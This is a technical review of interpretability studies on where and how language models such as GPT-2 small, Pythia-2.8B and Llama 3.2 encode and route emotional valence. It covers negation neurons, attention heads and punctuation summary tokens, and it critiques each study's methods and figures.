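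This measures how well an emotion vector matches the output vocabulary, and a model can use valence long before the valence takes that form. Hollowell says that only patching can show the direction of the causal difference in these models. Still, his results make it hard to treat "negative before positive" as a general rule about when valence becomes available.

A result in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) seems at first to support that rule. Gemma-2-9B-it played a game in which it had to choose a number to maximise points, and the prompt added that one choice would cause pain or that another would bring pleasure. Among the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, probes at the last token ranked verbal descriptions of pain, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", most accurately at layers 1 to 3. For pleasure, the best layers were 9 to 15.

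The split disappeared when the prompts gave the intensity as a number, with the best layers at 10 to 15 for pain and 10 to 13 for pleasure. When Bianco and Shiller searched the last five token positions, the order reversed, and the best layer for verbal intensity in the MLP outputs was 15 for pain and 5 for pleasure. The scale had only eight verbal labels, so swapping two neighbouring labels changes the rank correlation by 0.024, and a few swaps could move a peak to another layer. Bianco and Shiller also fitted and scored the probes on the same prompts. The probes perfectly separated pain and pleasure from the first two layers on, so there was no sign that either became detectable later than the other.

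Steering shows a different asymmetry. In *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, Camporese steered Qwen3-8B toward positive and negative valence at different layers, using the same direction for both. At a strength of 10, positive steering worked best at layers 12 to 16 of 36 and backfired in the last third of the network, while negative steering worked from layer 8 to layer 20. He used only four prompts and calls the result a pilot. In a separate test with eight prompts, positive steering at layer 19 with a strength of 40 made the text strongly positive, so the narrow range of layers for positive steering may partly reflect the strength used. Because both effects came from the same direction, unequal responses to positive and negative steering don't require two representations.

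Even the overall depth profile of valence varies between models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) compared the main component of emotion vectors with human valence ratings, without separating positive from negative emotions. With one set of stories, the match in Gemma-4-E4B peaked at about 38% of depth and fell almost to zero two layers later. Apertus 8B reached a similar peak but had the opposite profile. Results from two or three small models are therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

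### An experiment to decide the matter

A better test would use sentences that differ in only one single-token word, such as "My application was approved", "My application was denied" and "My application was filed". The positive and negative words should be equally common and equally far from neutral in human ratings. The experimenter would patch the valenced word and the last position separately, and report the signed effect at every layer as a fraction of that sentence pair's total effect. The answer words should be split into positive, neutral and negative lists, so that a drop in positive answers doesn't count as negativity.

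These curves would show when each kind of valence reaches the last position. To find out which components compute it, the experimenter would have to patch the output of each MLP layer and attention head, and then ablate the ones that matter. If a single process handles both kinds, the same components should produce opposite effects for "approved" and "denied". If there are two processes, ablating one group of components should remove the response to bad words and leave the response to good ones intact, and ablating another group should do the reverse.

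## How context changes a word's valence

A model can complete the movie prompts with lexical valence alone. Other sentences are harder:

- In "Don't doubt it", negation makes a negative word part of a reassurance.
- "Not bad" is mild praise.
- "The horror movie was terrifying" is also praise, but "The taxi ride was terrifying" is a complaint.
- In "Great, another meeting", a positive word expresses annoyance.
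- "I gained back all the weight I had lost" has no plainly valenced word. It is good news after an illness and bad news after a diet.

Word order limits where a model can make these adjustments, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. "Don't" comes before "doubt", so the model's layers can change the valence in the stream at "doubt" itself. But "another meeting" comes after "Great", so the stream at "Great" is the same in every layer as it is in "Great, we got the tickets", and any reversal has to happen at a later position.

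Sentence pairs like the two with "terrifying" also avoid the early peak built into word swaps. Both sentences end in the same word, so patching the stream there before the first layer changes nothing. The patch can have an effect only after attention has moved information from "horror" or "taxi" to that position, so the effect rises at the layer where context reaches the word.

### Negation in GPT-2 small

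Tigges and colleagues tracked the valence of individual words through GPT-2 small by measuring, after each layer, how far the residual stream at each word lay along a valence direction fitted after the first layer. They used the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you." In the first couple of layers, "fail" and "doubt" were negative and "like" was positive, matching their lexical valence. A few layers later, all three had changed sign.

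They then took 27 similar examples and compared the reading at the negated word after the first and tenth layers.

| Method used to find the direction | Readings that changed sign | Median size of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 96% | 107% |
| K-means | 96% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |

The sizes are relative to the initial reading, and they probably describe the new reading on the other side of zero. They can't be the total change, because a reading that moved by only 69% of its initial value would keep its sign. Under this interpretation, "doubt" ends up roughly as positive as it was negative, or somewhat less. A partial reversal would make sense, since "not bad" is weaker praise than "good".

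The sign changes suggest that GPT-2 small uses one direction for both lexical and contextual valence, and that later layers replace the lexical valence with the contextual one. A reading taken at "doubt" after the tenth layer would therefore be a poor measure of the word's lexical valence.

These are only readings, so they don't show that the model's predictions depend on the change. Measuring the same words without negation would also help, because the stream changes a great deal over nine layers for other reasons. But a drift that affected all words alike can't explain the result, because "fail" and "like" moved in opposite directions.

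### The "not hesitate" neuron

The components that write this change may be single neurons. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, which adds its own fixed vector to the stream when it is active. Tigges and colleagues compared these vectors with the valence direction and found a few that were unusually close to it. Several of those neurons respond to negation or contrast (layers count from 0):

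| Neuron | What activates it |
|---|---|
| Layer 3, neuron 1605 | "hesitate" after a negation |
| Layer 5, neuron 671 | Negative words after a contraction such as "didn't" |
| Layer 6, neuron 828 | "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative |
| Layer 6, neuron 1237 | "but" after "not bad" |

They compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate" and used direct logit attribution to measure how much each component contributed to neuron 1605's activation, instead of to the model's output. The main contributors were attention head 0 in layer 1, heads 10 and 11 in layer 3, and the MLP in layer 2.

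The likely sequence at "hesitate" is as follows:

1. Head 0 in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". This can bring information about the negation to "hesitate".
2. The layer-2 MLP responds differently as a result. Only a few of its neurons matter, and one of them, neuron 1154, generally detects words like "not", "no" and "don't".
3. Heads 10 and 11 in layer 3 add more information before that layer's MLP runs.
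4. Neuron 1605 becomes active and writes along the valence direction, presumably towards the positive end.

Neuron 1154 is active at "hesitate" after "always" and inactive after "not", which is odd for a negation detector. If it contributes to the difference between the two contexts, it must normally suppress neuron 1605, and a preceding "not" must remove that suppression.

This sequence is complete by layer 3, which fits the sign changes seen after a few layers. But the evidence is an attribution for one pair of sentences, and Tigges and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. Ablating neuron 1605 and checking whether "hesitate" still changes sign would test this directly.

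It is also unclear from these neurons whether GPT-2 small has a general rule for negation. The model may have learned the stock phrase "Do not hesitate to contact us" as a unit. Neuron 671 looks more general, because it responds to negative words as a class. But many phrase-specific neurons could produce the same 27 results as one general rule if the phrases were common enough. Testing rare combinations, such as "not lugubrious", would help distinguish between these explanations.

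### Hatua's test of early and late layers

Hatua also used the 12-layer GPT-2 to test whether early layers detect word valence and later layers adjust it to context. A linear probe on the final layer classified held-out text as positive or negative with 95% accuracy. Each experiment patched activations between two sentences, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probe's probability changed. The results therefore describe the probe's output, which may differ from the model's next-word prediction.

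The first set of experiments, with a dataset of 1,000 cases, concerns lexical valence. Hatua reports three results for layers 0 to 3:

- Swapping a positive word for a negative one had the strongest effects in these layers, with a peak at layer 0.
- Patching the valenced word had more effect than patching other words. The average difference was 0.147, and it was clearest in layer 1.
- The effects were stable across contexts. Their variability averaged 0.038, compared with 0.356 in layers 4 to 11.

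The first two results follow largely from the design, because patching a word's early stream amounts to replacing the word.

The third result seems more informative, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim it is meant to support. If layer 0 holds only lexical valence, patching "bad" over "good" there would make "The movie was good" more negative but "The movie was not good" more positive, because later layers still apply the negation. The effect of patching should therefore depend strongly on context. Stable effects suggest that the contexts didn't reverse the word's valence, or that the probe mostly failed to detect the reversal.

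The higher variability in later layers could have a simple cause too. Patching the word has little effect by then, so if Hatua measured variability relative to the average effect, dividing by that small average would make the variability large.

The second set of experiments uses 8,000 sentence pairs that cover 14 kinds of contextual change. The table shows where the effects peaked.

| Peak | Kinds of change | Example |
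|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | Strong, medium and intensified word swaps | "incredible" → "abysmal" |
| Layer 11 | Simple and intensified negation | "nice" → "not nice" |
| Layer 11 | Sarcasm, stacked intensifiers | "Perfect, amazing weather" → "Perfect, decent weather" |
| Layer 0 | Comparisons, steps on a scale | "better than expected" → "worse than expected" |
| Layer 1 | Double negation, weakened intensifiers | "wasn't bad at all, actually decent" → "wasn't good at all, actually disappointing" |
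| Layer 2 | Domain, varied intensity | "horror movie was haunting" → "romantic comedy was haunting" |
| Layers 1 and 11 (listed under both) | Conditional or actual | "would have been outstanding if not for" → "was outstanding despite" |

Across all pairs, the late layers (8 to 11) accounted for 46% of the summed effects, the middle layers (4 to 7) for 39% and the early layers for 15%. No kind of change peaked in the middle layers, where Hatua had predicted a peak. Hatua concludes that GPT-2 integrates most context in its late layers, through one shared mechanism.

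Three of the kinds of change that peaked at layer 11 just swap one valenced word for another. The lexical experiments made the same kind of swap but found a peak at layer 0. A difference between lexical and contextual processing can't explain the different peaks, so the measurement must have changed. Most likely, the two sets of experiments patched different positions, a difference that was enough to move the peak in the invented model used earlier.

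Adding up the effects could also overstate the role of late layers. Suppose GPT-2 carried contextual valence to the last position in four equal steps, in layers 4 to 7, and then left it unchanged. Patching the residual stream at that position would restore 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the effect in those layers, and 100% in each of layers 8 to 11. The late layers would then receive 62% of the total and the middle layers 38%, although only the middle layers carried the valence there. This objection would fail if Hatua patched each layer's own output instead of the residual stream, but the description of the method mentions only "activations". Readers could check this in the public code.

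Using a probe on the final layer adds to the problem because a patch in layer 11 reaches the probe almost directly, while later layers can weaken or undo the effect of an earlier patch. Even so, the middle layers' 39% is more than the third they would get from an even split, so they are hard to rule out.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. It reports both 14 and 15 kinds of change, and gives the share that peaks at layer 11 as both 57% and 53%. The cause is probably the conditional sentences, which appear in both the early list and the late one. The share is 8 out of 14 (57%) if they are counted once, as late, and 8 out of 15 (53%) if they are counted twice.

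A more serious inconsistency affects the claim of a shared mechanism. Hatua reports that 13 of 15 kinds of change have layers 9, 10 and 11 as their three most important layers, but also that seven of the 15 peak in layers 0 to 2. If both statements use the same measure, each kind's peak layer must be among its top three, so at most eight kinds could have layers 9, 10 and 11 as their top three.

Some of the pairs also don't isolate the context they are named after. The sarcasm example changes "amazing" to "decent", which weakens a positive word without changing the irony. A model that didn't detect the irony could give the same result. A better pair would keep "Great, another meeting" unchanged and put "I love seeing this team" before it in one version and "I have a deadline in an hour" in the other.

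The domain pairs come closer to testing the effect of context, because "haunting" is the same word in both sentences. Layers 2, 3 and 4 mattered most for these pairs. If Hatua patched "haunting", the film's genre reaches the adjective about as early as negation reaches "hesitate". If the patch covered "horror", the early peak is again a result of the experiment's design.

The negation results and a late peak could both be correct. GPT-2 may change the valence of "doubt" at the word itself within a few layers, and the result may not reach the last position until much later. In that case, the late layers would be moving contextual valence rather than computing it.

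### Emotion inferred from situations

A sentence such as "I gained back all the weight I had lost" requires a model to infer valence from the situation described. Most studies of this kind of inference examine which emotion a text expresses, a finer distinction than positive or negative.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) asked ten instruction-tuned models, from Llama 3.2 1B to models of about 14 billion parameters, to name the emotion in 6,800 short descriptions of events. The writer of each description had labelled it with one of 13 emotions, and the researchers analysed the cases where the model agreed with the writer. Linear probes for emotion at the last token grew more accurate until around the middle layers and then levelled off, at layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B.

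Patching at the last token gave a similar result. In Llama 3.2 1B, copying attention outputs from a text with another emotion changed the model's answer mainly around layers 9 to 11, and copying MLP outputs changed it in slightly later layers. Layer 9 was also the first where the last token attended to emotionally important words. Tak and colleagues infer that attention gathers emotional information from earlier words and the MLPs that follow process it.

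Both measurements show when this information reaches the last token. Every prompt ends with the same few words, so nothing at that token distinguishes one story from another in the first layers. The model could have computed that an event was bad much earlier, at the words that describe it.

Tak and colleagues found that the final layers mattered most on a task with similar syntax but no emotion, which is some evidence that the middle layers aren't simply where every answer reaches the last token. However, each patch covered five layers, nearly a third of Llama 3.2 1B, so the exact range of layers 9 to 11 is uncertain.

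Their closest test of valence used the writers' ratings of how pleasant each event was. They trained a probe to predict these ratings from the stream, removed the part of its vector $v$ that overlapped with vectors for other judgments (such as who was responsible), and added the rest to the stream:

$$x \leftarrow x + \beta\,\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad z = (I-P)\,v$$

Here $P$ projects onto the other vectors and $\beta$ sets the strength. At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, a positive $\beta$ made the model answer with joy and pride more often, and a negative $\beta$ led to more sadness, guilt and anger. The same change gave implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones. So in this model, pleasantness affects the choice of emotion mainly in the middle layers, at least at the last token.

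In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes at five depths to classify about 400,000 Reddit-style comments as neutral or one of six emotions.

| Depth | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (embedding) | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 100% | 78.8% | 76.7% |

The probes at the embedding layer did about as well as guessing among seven classes, but this doesn't contradict the evidence that embeddings hold lexical valence. The probes used only the last token, and the almost exact chance score suggests that this token came from the chat template. If so, it was the same for every comment and carried no information about the emotion.

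Accuracy in LLaMA 3.2-3B changes by less than a percentage point from the halfway point on, so its "peak" is a plateau. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) also found a broad middle region in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with one probe reaching 63.6% at layer 11. Zhang and Zhong's labels add some uncertainty because another Qwen model assigned them, and one of their examples of sadness is "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

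### Different depth profiles in Apertus and Gemma

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* avoids the last-token problem by averaging the stream over all the tokens in a story. Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. The table gives the correlation between the main component of the 171 resulting vectors and human valence ratings, first for the Apertus stories and then for the Gemma stories.

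| Layer | Apertus-8B (32 layers) | Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 / 0.37 | 0.20 / 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.01 / 0.67 |
| 13 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.83 |
| 18 | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.19 |
| 21 | 0.69 / 0.57 | 0.16 / 0.14 |
| 23 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| 31 | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.15 / 0.17 |

The main component correlates with valence early in Gemma but not later, and only in the second half of the network in Apertus. Because this component shows only what varies most, the correlation can fall to zero while valence remains just as easy to read. The correlations therefore don't establish that Gemma loses valence or that Apertus lacks it in the first half.

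This probably happened in Gemma. The correlation drops sharply between layers 16 and 17, but the overall arrangement of the 171 vectors stays similar across all the layers. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* concludes that Gemma preserves the valence information. In Apertus, the correlation on its own stories stays at almost exactly 0.015 from layer 2 to layer 8, as if one unrelated component dominated and hardly changed. The higher values at layer 1 suggest that some valence was present before this component became dominant.

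The study's abstract calls valence "absent" from Apertus's early layers, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Fitting a valence probe at each layer, or comparing several components with the ratings, would show whether the two models really differ. The study also has no causal test, so it can't show where either model uses valence.

Results also differ within a model family. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), the emotion vectors of a base Gemma model formed a stable arrangement across a broad band of late-middle layers, whereas valence peaked early in Gemma-4-E4B. However, that study compared whole arrangements of vectors across layers, so both results could hold in one model.

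### Texts without emotion words

A model can often classify emotional text by finding a word such as "devastated". *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out that when texts contain such words, a probe that detects the emotion and one that detects the word give the same results. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tried to separate emotion detection from word detection with 96 short scenes that convey emotions without naming them. In one scene about grief, the table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photo and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat.

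The experiments covered base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Probes at the end of the prompt separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. They also classified 24 detailed but unemotional scenes as neutral, so they weren't just detecting vivid writing. Telling eight emotions apart was harder. On a scale where 1 is perfect, scores fell from about 1.00 for text with emotion words to between 0.93 and 0.99 for text without them, and the drop was largest for the smallest models.

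The early result is about emotional charge, not valence. The emotional scenes included both joy and grief, so a probe could separate them from neutral scenes without distinguishing good events from bad ones. Training a probe on Keeman's data to separate pleasant scenes from unpleasant ones could test for valence.

Keeman also patched activations from texts with emotion words into the scenes. All 17 patches from a text with a different emotion succeeded, compared with 75% to 87.5% of the patches from a text with the same emotion. Keeman concludes that the patches carried a general signal of emotional importance, which helped the model classify the scene correctly. But Keeman also defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, the 17 successes would mean that the patches carried a specific emotion, which is nearly the opposite of Keeman's conclusion.

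In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the attention output of layer 9 lowered accuracy by 52.5% on text with emotion words and by 91.7% on the scenes. Layer 9 is also where the patching effects began in Tak and colleagues' study of this model. For 12 of the 16 attention layers, removing that layer alone lowered accuracy on the scenes by more than 20%, but only one layer had that large an effect on text with emotion words. The smallest model therefore seems to need most of its attention layers to infer an emotion from a situation. In the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, at most one attention layer had such an effect, perhaps because other layers compensated.

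Even these scenes don't rule out lexical valence as the source of the early signal. Keeman checked them against lists of about 20 to 25 words per emotion, but words that don't name emotions, such as "urn", can still carry valence. GPT-2 small's first-layer valence direction already picks out nouns such as "migraine", so a model could detect grief in the kitchen scene by adding up the associations of "urn", "cold" and "untouched".

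The sentence about regained weight could test whether a model infers valence from the whole situation or only adds up the valence of individual words. "After my illness, I gained back all the weight I had lost" is good news despite the negative noun "illness", while "After my diet, I gained back all the weight I had lost" is bad news even though "diet" is fairly neutral. A model that only added up word valence would rate the first sentence lower, and a model that used the whole situation would rate it higher. The layer at which the order reversed would show where context had outweighed the valence of the individual words.

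## How valence travels from the word to the point of prediction

The third premise of the common answer is that attention carries a word's valence forward. In the running prompt, twelve positions separate the adjective from the final "is". Attention must carry something across them, but the premise doesn't specify the route, or whether the heads carry valence or the identity of the word.

On the direct route, a late head at the final "is" attends to the adjective and copies its valence. On the other route, one head copies the valence to a summary token in between, and a later head copies it from there to the last token. A summary token is one with no valence of its own, such as a comma, a period or a repeated noun. Tigges and colleagues call this second pattern the "summarization motif".

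Write $\Delta u$ for $\bar u_{pos}-\bar u_{neg}$, the difference between the average output vectors of the positive and negative next words. Leaving aside normalisation and any processing by other layers, a head $d$ that reads the adjective directly adds

$$a^{d}_{18,6}\,\big(x_6W^{d}_{OV}\big)\cdot\Delta u$$

to the logit difference. A writer $w$ and a reader $r$ that use the second "movie" as a relay together add

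$$a^{w}_{17,6}\,a^{r}_{18,17}\,\big(x_6W^{w}_{OV}W^{r}_{OV}\big)\cdot\Delta u$$

The relay needs two attention weights and two head matrices, and the reader has to be in a later layer than the writer.

### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues found both routes in GPT-2 small by working backwards from the output. They first used path patching to find the heads whose direct effect on the final residual stream changed the logit difference by at least 5%. These were heads 10.4, 9.2, 10.1 and 8.5. The name 10.4 means head 4 in layer 10, with both numbers counted from 0.

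They then checked which positions these heads attend to from the final "is". They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector, the vector a head computes from a position and passes on. Without this correction, a head could seem to rely on a position from which it copies almost nothing.

Heads 10.4, 9.2 and 10.1 attended most to the adjective and verb. Head 8.5 attended mainly to the second "movie", and 9.2 attended to it as well. Path patching into 8.5 and 9.2 then identified two heads, 7.1 and 7.5, that supply the information 8.5 and 9.2 take from that position. A lower threshold added three weaker heads (6.4, 9.10 and 11.9), for a total of nine.

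| Role | Heads | Attend from | Attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary writers | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Second "movie" | Adjective and verb |
| Summary readers | 8.5, 9.10 | Final "is" | Second "movie" |
| Mixed reader | 9.2 | Final "is" | Adjective, verb and second "movie" |
| Direct readers | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Final "is" | Adjective and verb |

The first "movie" can't relay the adjective's valence because it comes before the adjective. The comma right after the adjective could, but patching attention outputs had an effect only at the second "movie". So in this prompt, valence moves to the noun the verdict is about rather than spreading to every later token.

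To check the circuit, Tigges and colleagues patched all nine heads at the adjective and verb positions. This flipped 97% of predictions and moved the logit difference by 75%. That 75% must be on a scale where 100% is a complete reversal, since an average loss of 75% of the original difference couldn't flip nearly every prediction. The remaining 25% presumably depends on components outside the circuit, which the search could have missed because it covered almost only attention heads, and self-repair can hide some of those.

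Patching the same positions along the valence direction alone flipped 58.3% of predictions and moved the logit difference by 54.8%, about 73% of the full patch's effect. Most of what these heads pick up at "horrible" is therefore a general valence signal. The rest could be the word's identity or valence along other directions.

The relay seems to be the smaller of the two routes. Patching head 7.1 through heads 8.5 and 9.2, which read its output, shifted the logit difference by 7%, and patching head 7.5 shifted it by 4%. These figures are small next to 75%, though they exclude head 6.4 and anything that head 9.10 reads.

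The direct readers in layers 10 and 11 still read the adjective's position, so GPT-2 small uses the valence stored there almost until the end of the network. The earliest of the nine heads is in layer 6, and in the negation examples the valence of words like "doubt" had changed sign within a few layers. If the same heads handle negated sentences, they probably read a word's contextual valence, not its lexical valence. The circuit analysis didn't test this because it covered only the movie prompt.

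### Stories about two people

A model can finish the movie prompt by adding up all the valence in the text. Tigges and colleagues wrote a second task in which this method fails.

In one of its stories, Carl hates parties and avoids them. The next sentence is "Jack loves parties, and joins them whenever possible." Both men then receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends with "Jack feels very".

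The score is the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous". The two characters always have opposite attitudes, so the model can't rely on the valence of the whole text and has to find the attitude of the person in the last sentence. Pythia-2.8B was the smallest model that could do this.

Five heads had the largest direct effect on the answer: 12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10 and 22.5. From the last token, "very", none of them attended most to "loves". The top position was always the repeated name "Jack" or the word "feels". From those two positions, in turn, the top position was the comma after "Jack loves parties". The valence thus seems to take three steps:

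1. It moves from "loves" to the comma that ends the phrase. Tigges and colleagues did not work out which heads do this.
2. Heads such as 12.17 and 12.2 copy it from the comma to the second "Jack" and to "feels".
3. The five heads listed above copy it from there to "very".

Some heads take part in both of the last two steps. Head 12.2 copies from the comma to "feels" and from "feels" to "very". A head processes all positions at once, so it can't read at "very" what it has just written at "feels". Earlier layers must already have written something useful at "feels".

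Path patching confirmed that the comma matters to heads 12.2 and 12.17, since the commas had a greater effect through these two heads than any other position in the story. In the 2023 version of their paper, Tigges and colleagues wrote that the heads relied "partially" on the comma. In the 2024 version they wrote "primarily", although they described the experiment in the same way.

### Commas against phrases

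Attention to a comma doesn't show how much valence the comma supplies. To measure that, Tigges and colleagues replaced value vectors with those from a story in which the attitudes were swapped, and froze the attention weights. They did this in three ways:

- Replacing the value vectors at the phrases before the commas ("Jack loves parties"), while the commas and periods kept their original ones, lowered the logit difference by 38%.
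- Replacing those at the commas and periods alone lowered it by 37%.
- Replacing all of them lowered it by 75%.

In Pythia-2.8B, half of the total effect comes from valence stored at punctuation, such as commas. This valence originates in the phrase before the punctuation, but by the time the later heads read it, changing the phrase no longer affects it.

It isn't clear which tokens count as punctuation here. The 2023 version gives the same 37% for "the two commas alone". If the periods were included, some of the effect could come from "joins them whenever possible", which also expresses Jack's attitude and ends in a period.

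The 75% is probably on a different scale from the circuit results in GPT-2 small. The same experiment lowered the logit difference by up to 181% in other models, which makes sense if a 100% drop brings it to zero and a 200% drop fully reverses it. On that scale, replacing every value vector in Pythia-2.8B produced less than half of a full reversal. The rest must then depend on where the heads attend, because the last token is the same in both stories and a difference can reach it only through value vectors or attention weights. With the attention weights frozen, the experiment also doesn't show how the model finds the right comma. The comma must hold some information about whose attitude it summarises, or "Jack" could just as well attend to the comma after "Carl hates parties".

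The sample may also have been small. Tigges and colleagues (2023) report that they used only the first 16 stories where the full set would have taken too much computing, but they don't say which experiments those were.

Pythia-2.8B seems to use partly different mechanisms to read the phrases and the summaries at the commas. When Tigges and colleagues broke down the effects by head, some heads responded mainly to changes at the phrases and others mainly to changes at the commas. Only one responded strongly to both. If the model simply attended to any position with strong valence, the same heads should have responded in both cases.

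### The effect of distance

A relay could be more useful when the valenced phrase is far from the end of the prompt. Tigges and colleagues tested this by ending each preference phrase with a period and adding irrelevant text after it. In one example, a sentence about John loving parties is followed by one about how he "has a red hat and wears it everywhere". They again replaced value vectors in Pythia-2.8B, either at the periods after the preference phrases or at the phrases themselves, and divided the effect at the periods by the effect at the phrases.

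| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Period effect ÷ phrase effect | Periods' share of the two effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

(The last column is the ratio $r$ converted to $r/(1+r)$.)

With 22 extra tokens, the periods matter 15% more than the phrases. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summary tokens may become more important as models handle longer texts, and they call the result a first step.

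The ratio alone doesn't show that the periods gain influence, because it would also rise if their effect stayed the same while the phrases lost influence. Publishing the two effects separately would show which happened. The longest insertion is about one sentence long, so the result is weak evidence about documents of several pages, where an opinion might pass through many summary tokens or be repeated often enough to need none.

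Distance can't be the only factor either. In the original stories, only a few words separate the comma from the end of the sentence, yet the ratio of punctuation to phrases was 0.97. Based on the table, it should have been between 0.29 and 0.63. The original patch covered four punctuation marks, if the 2024 description is right, and a mid-sentence comma may work differently from a period.

### Six more models

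Tigges and colleagues repeated the comma experiment in six other models. The overall size of the effects varies so much between models that only comparisons within a model make sense, so the last column shows the punctuation effect divided by the effect of replacing everything.

| Model | All value vectors | Phrases only | Commas and periods only | Punctuation as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
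| Pythia-2.8B | −75% | −38% | −37% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9B | −152% | −46% | −68% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | −155% | −16% | −100% | 65% |
| Gemma-2B | −152% | −68% | −42% | 28% |
| Gemma-7B | −120% | −42% | −52% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8B | −181% | −71% | −72% | 40% |
| Qwen-7B | −145% | −32% | −36% | 25% |

Punctuation has a sizeable effect in every model, so the relay isn't unique to Pythia. Punctuation matters about six times as much as the phrases in Mistral-7B, but less than the phrases in Gemma-2B.

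The two partial effects add up to the whole only in Pythia-2.8B. They cover less than half of it in Qwen-7B, and between 72% and 79% in the other five models. The words after the comma may explain some of the gap, because "joins" and "avoids" also carry valence but belong to neither the pre-comma phrases nor the punctuation. Alternatively, later layers may respond weakly when only the phrase or only the comma has changed, and strongly when both have. Patching "and joins them whenever possible" on its own would separate these explanations.

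### Commas in movie reviews

Real reviews are a harder test because their commas can fall anywhere. Tigges and colleagues took sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that had at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, while guessing would give 50%. In every layer, they then replaced parts of the residual stream with their average.

| What they removed | Where | Logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
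|---|---|---|---|
| Valence direction | All tokens | −71% | 62% |
| Random directions | All tokens | Less than 1% change | Less than 1% change |
| Valence direction | Commas only | −18% | 82% |
| Entire residual stream | Commas only | −17% | 81% |

The last two rows show that removing all the information at the commas did hardly more damage than removing the valence direction alone, so nearly all the information at commas that matters for this task lies along that direction. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, a good deal of the information that the heads took from the adjective and verb lay outside it. A summary token may therefore hold valence with less other information mixed in than the original word does.

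The abstract of the 2023 version gives the same losses as percentages of above-chance accuracy, which is the 50 points between guessing and a perfect score. It reports that removing the direction eliminates 76% of this accuracy, "nearly half of which (36%)" comes from the commas. These percentages correspond to drops of 38 and 18 points, so the commas account for 18/38, or 47%, of the loss.

The logit difference gives a lower estimate, with the commas accounting for 18 of the 71 points lost, or about a quarter. Accuracy depends heavily on sentences the model only just gets right, because a small change is enough to make those answers wrong. The logit difference counts the full size of every change, so a quarter is the better estimate of how much of the signal passes through commas.

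Both shares may be too small. Removing the direction at all tokens may also delete the answer at the last token, which would inflate the total that each share is divided by. And when the commas carry no valence, attention heads can still read it directly from the original words. They may do so more than usual, which would make the commas' effect look smaller.

The experiment would have been more convincing if Tigges and colleagues had also removed the valence direction at an equal number of other neutral tokens, such as "the" or "of". If that lowered accuracy just as much, valence would be spread over all the words that follow an opinion, and commas would have no special role. In the GPT-2 small circuit and the mood stories, one position did matter more than its neighbours, but those prompts all follow a template.

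### Punctuation in other tasks

Models may use punctuation to summarise text in general, including in tasks unrelated to valence. Chauhan and Geiger (2024), in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, found that after training on logic puzzles, GPT-2 small gathered information about rules and sentences at the periods.

The pattern was weaker in larger models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion on similar puzzles, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the residual stream to zero after one layer at a time, either at the periods and question marks or at every other token. Punctuation is necessary at a layer if zeroing it there makes accuracy collapse,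 and sufficient if accuracy survives zeroing all the other tokens. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

Most of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, so it is less impressive than it looks. In the example puzzles, the question mark is the last token, and the model answers from there. Any model that answers from the last token uses only that position after the final layer, whatever the token is. In layers 0 to 4, the periods alone were necessary but not sufficient.

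Setting activations to zero also gave a contradictory result in layer 4 of GPT-2. Accuracy was high when every token except the question mark was zeroed, but low when only the periods were zeroed. The second case keeps the question mark and other tokens too, so lost information can't explain the lower accuracy. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. Whatever the cause, a drop in accuracy in this test doesn't prove that the model needed information from the zeroed tokens.

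A patching experiment by Chauhan and colleagues avoids this problem. They took two puzzles, copied the activations at the first period from one into the other, and checked whether the model now answered as if it had read the other puzzle's first sentence. In GPT-2 this worked best at layer 4, by which point copying the activations from the sentence no longer worked. In DeepSeek, the success rate jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back to 20% in later layers. This is the pattern expected of a relay, in which information leaves the sentence as it arrives at the period. In Gemma, copying the activations at the period had almost no effect.

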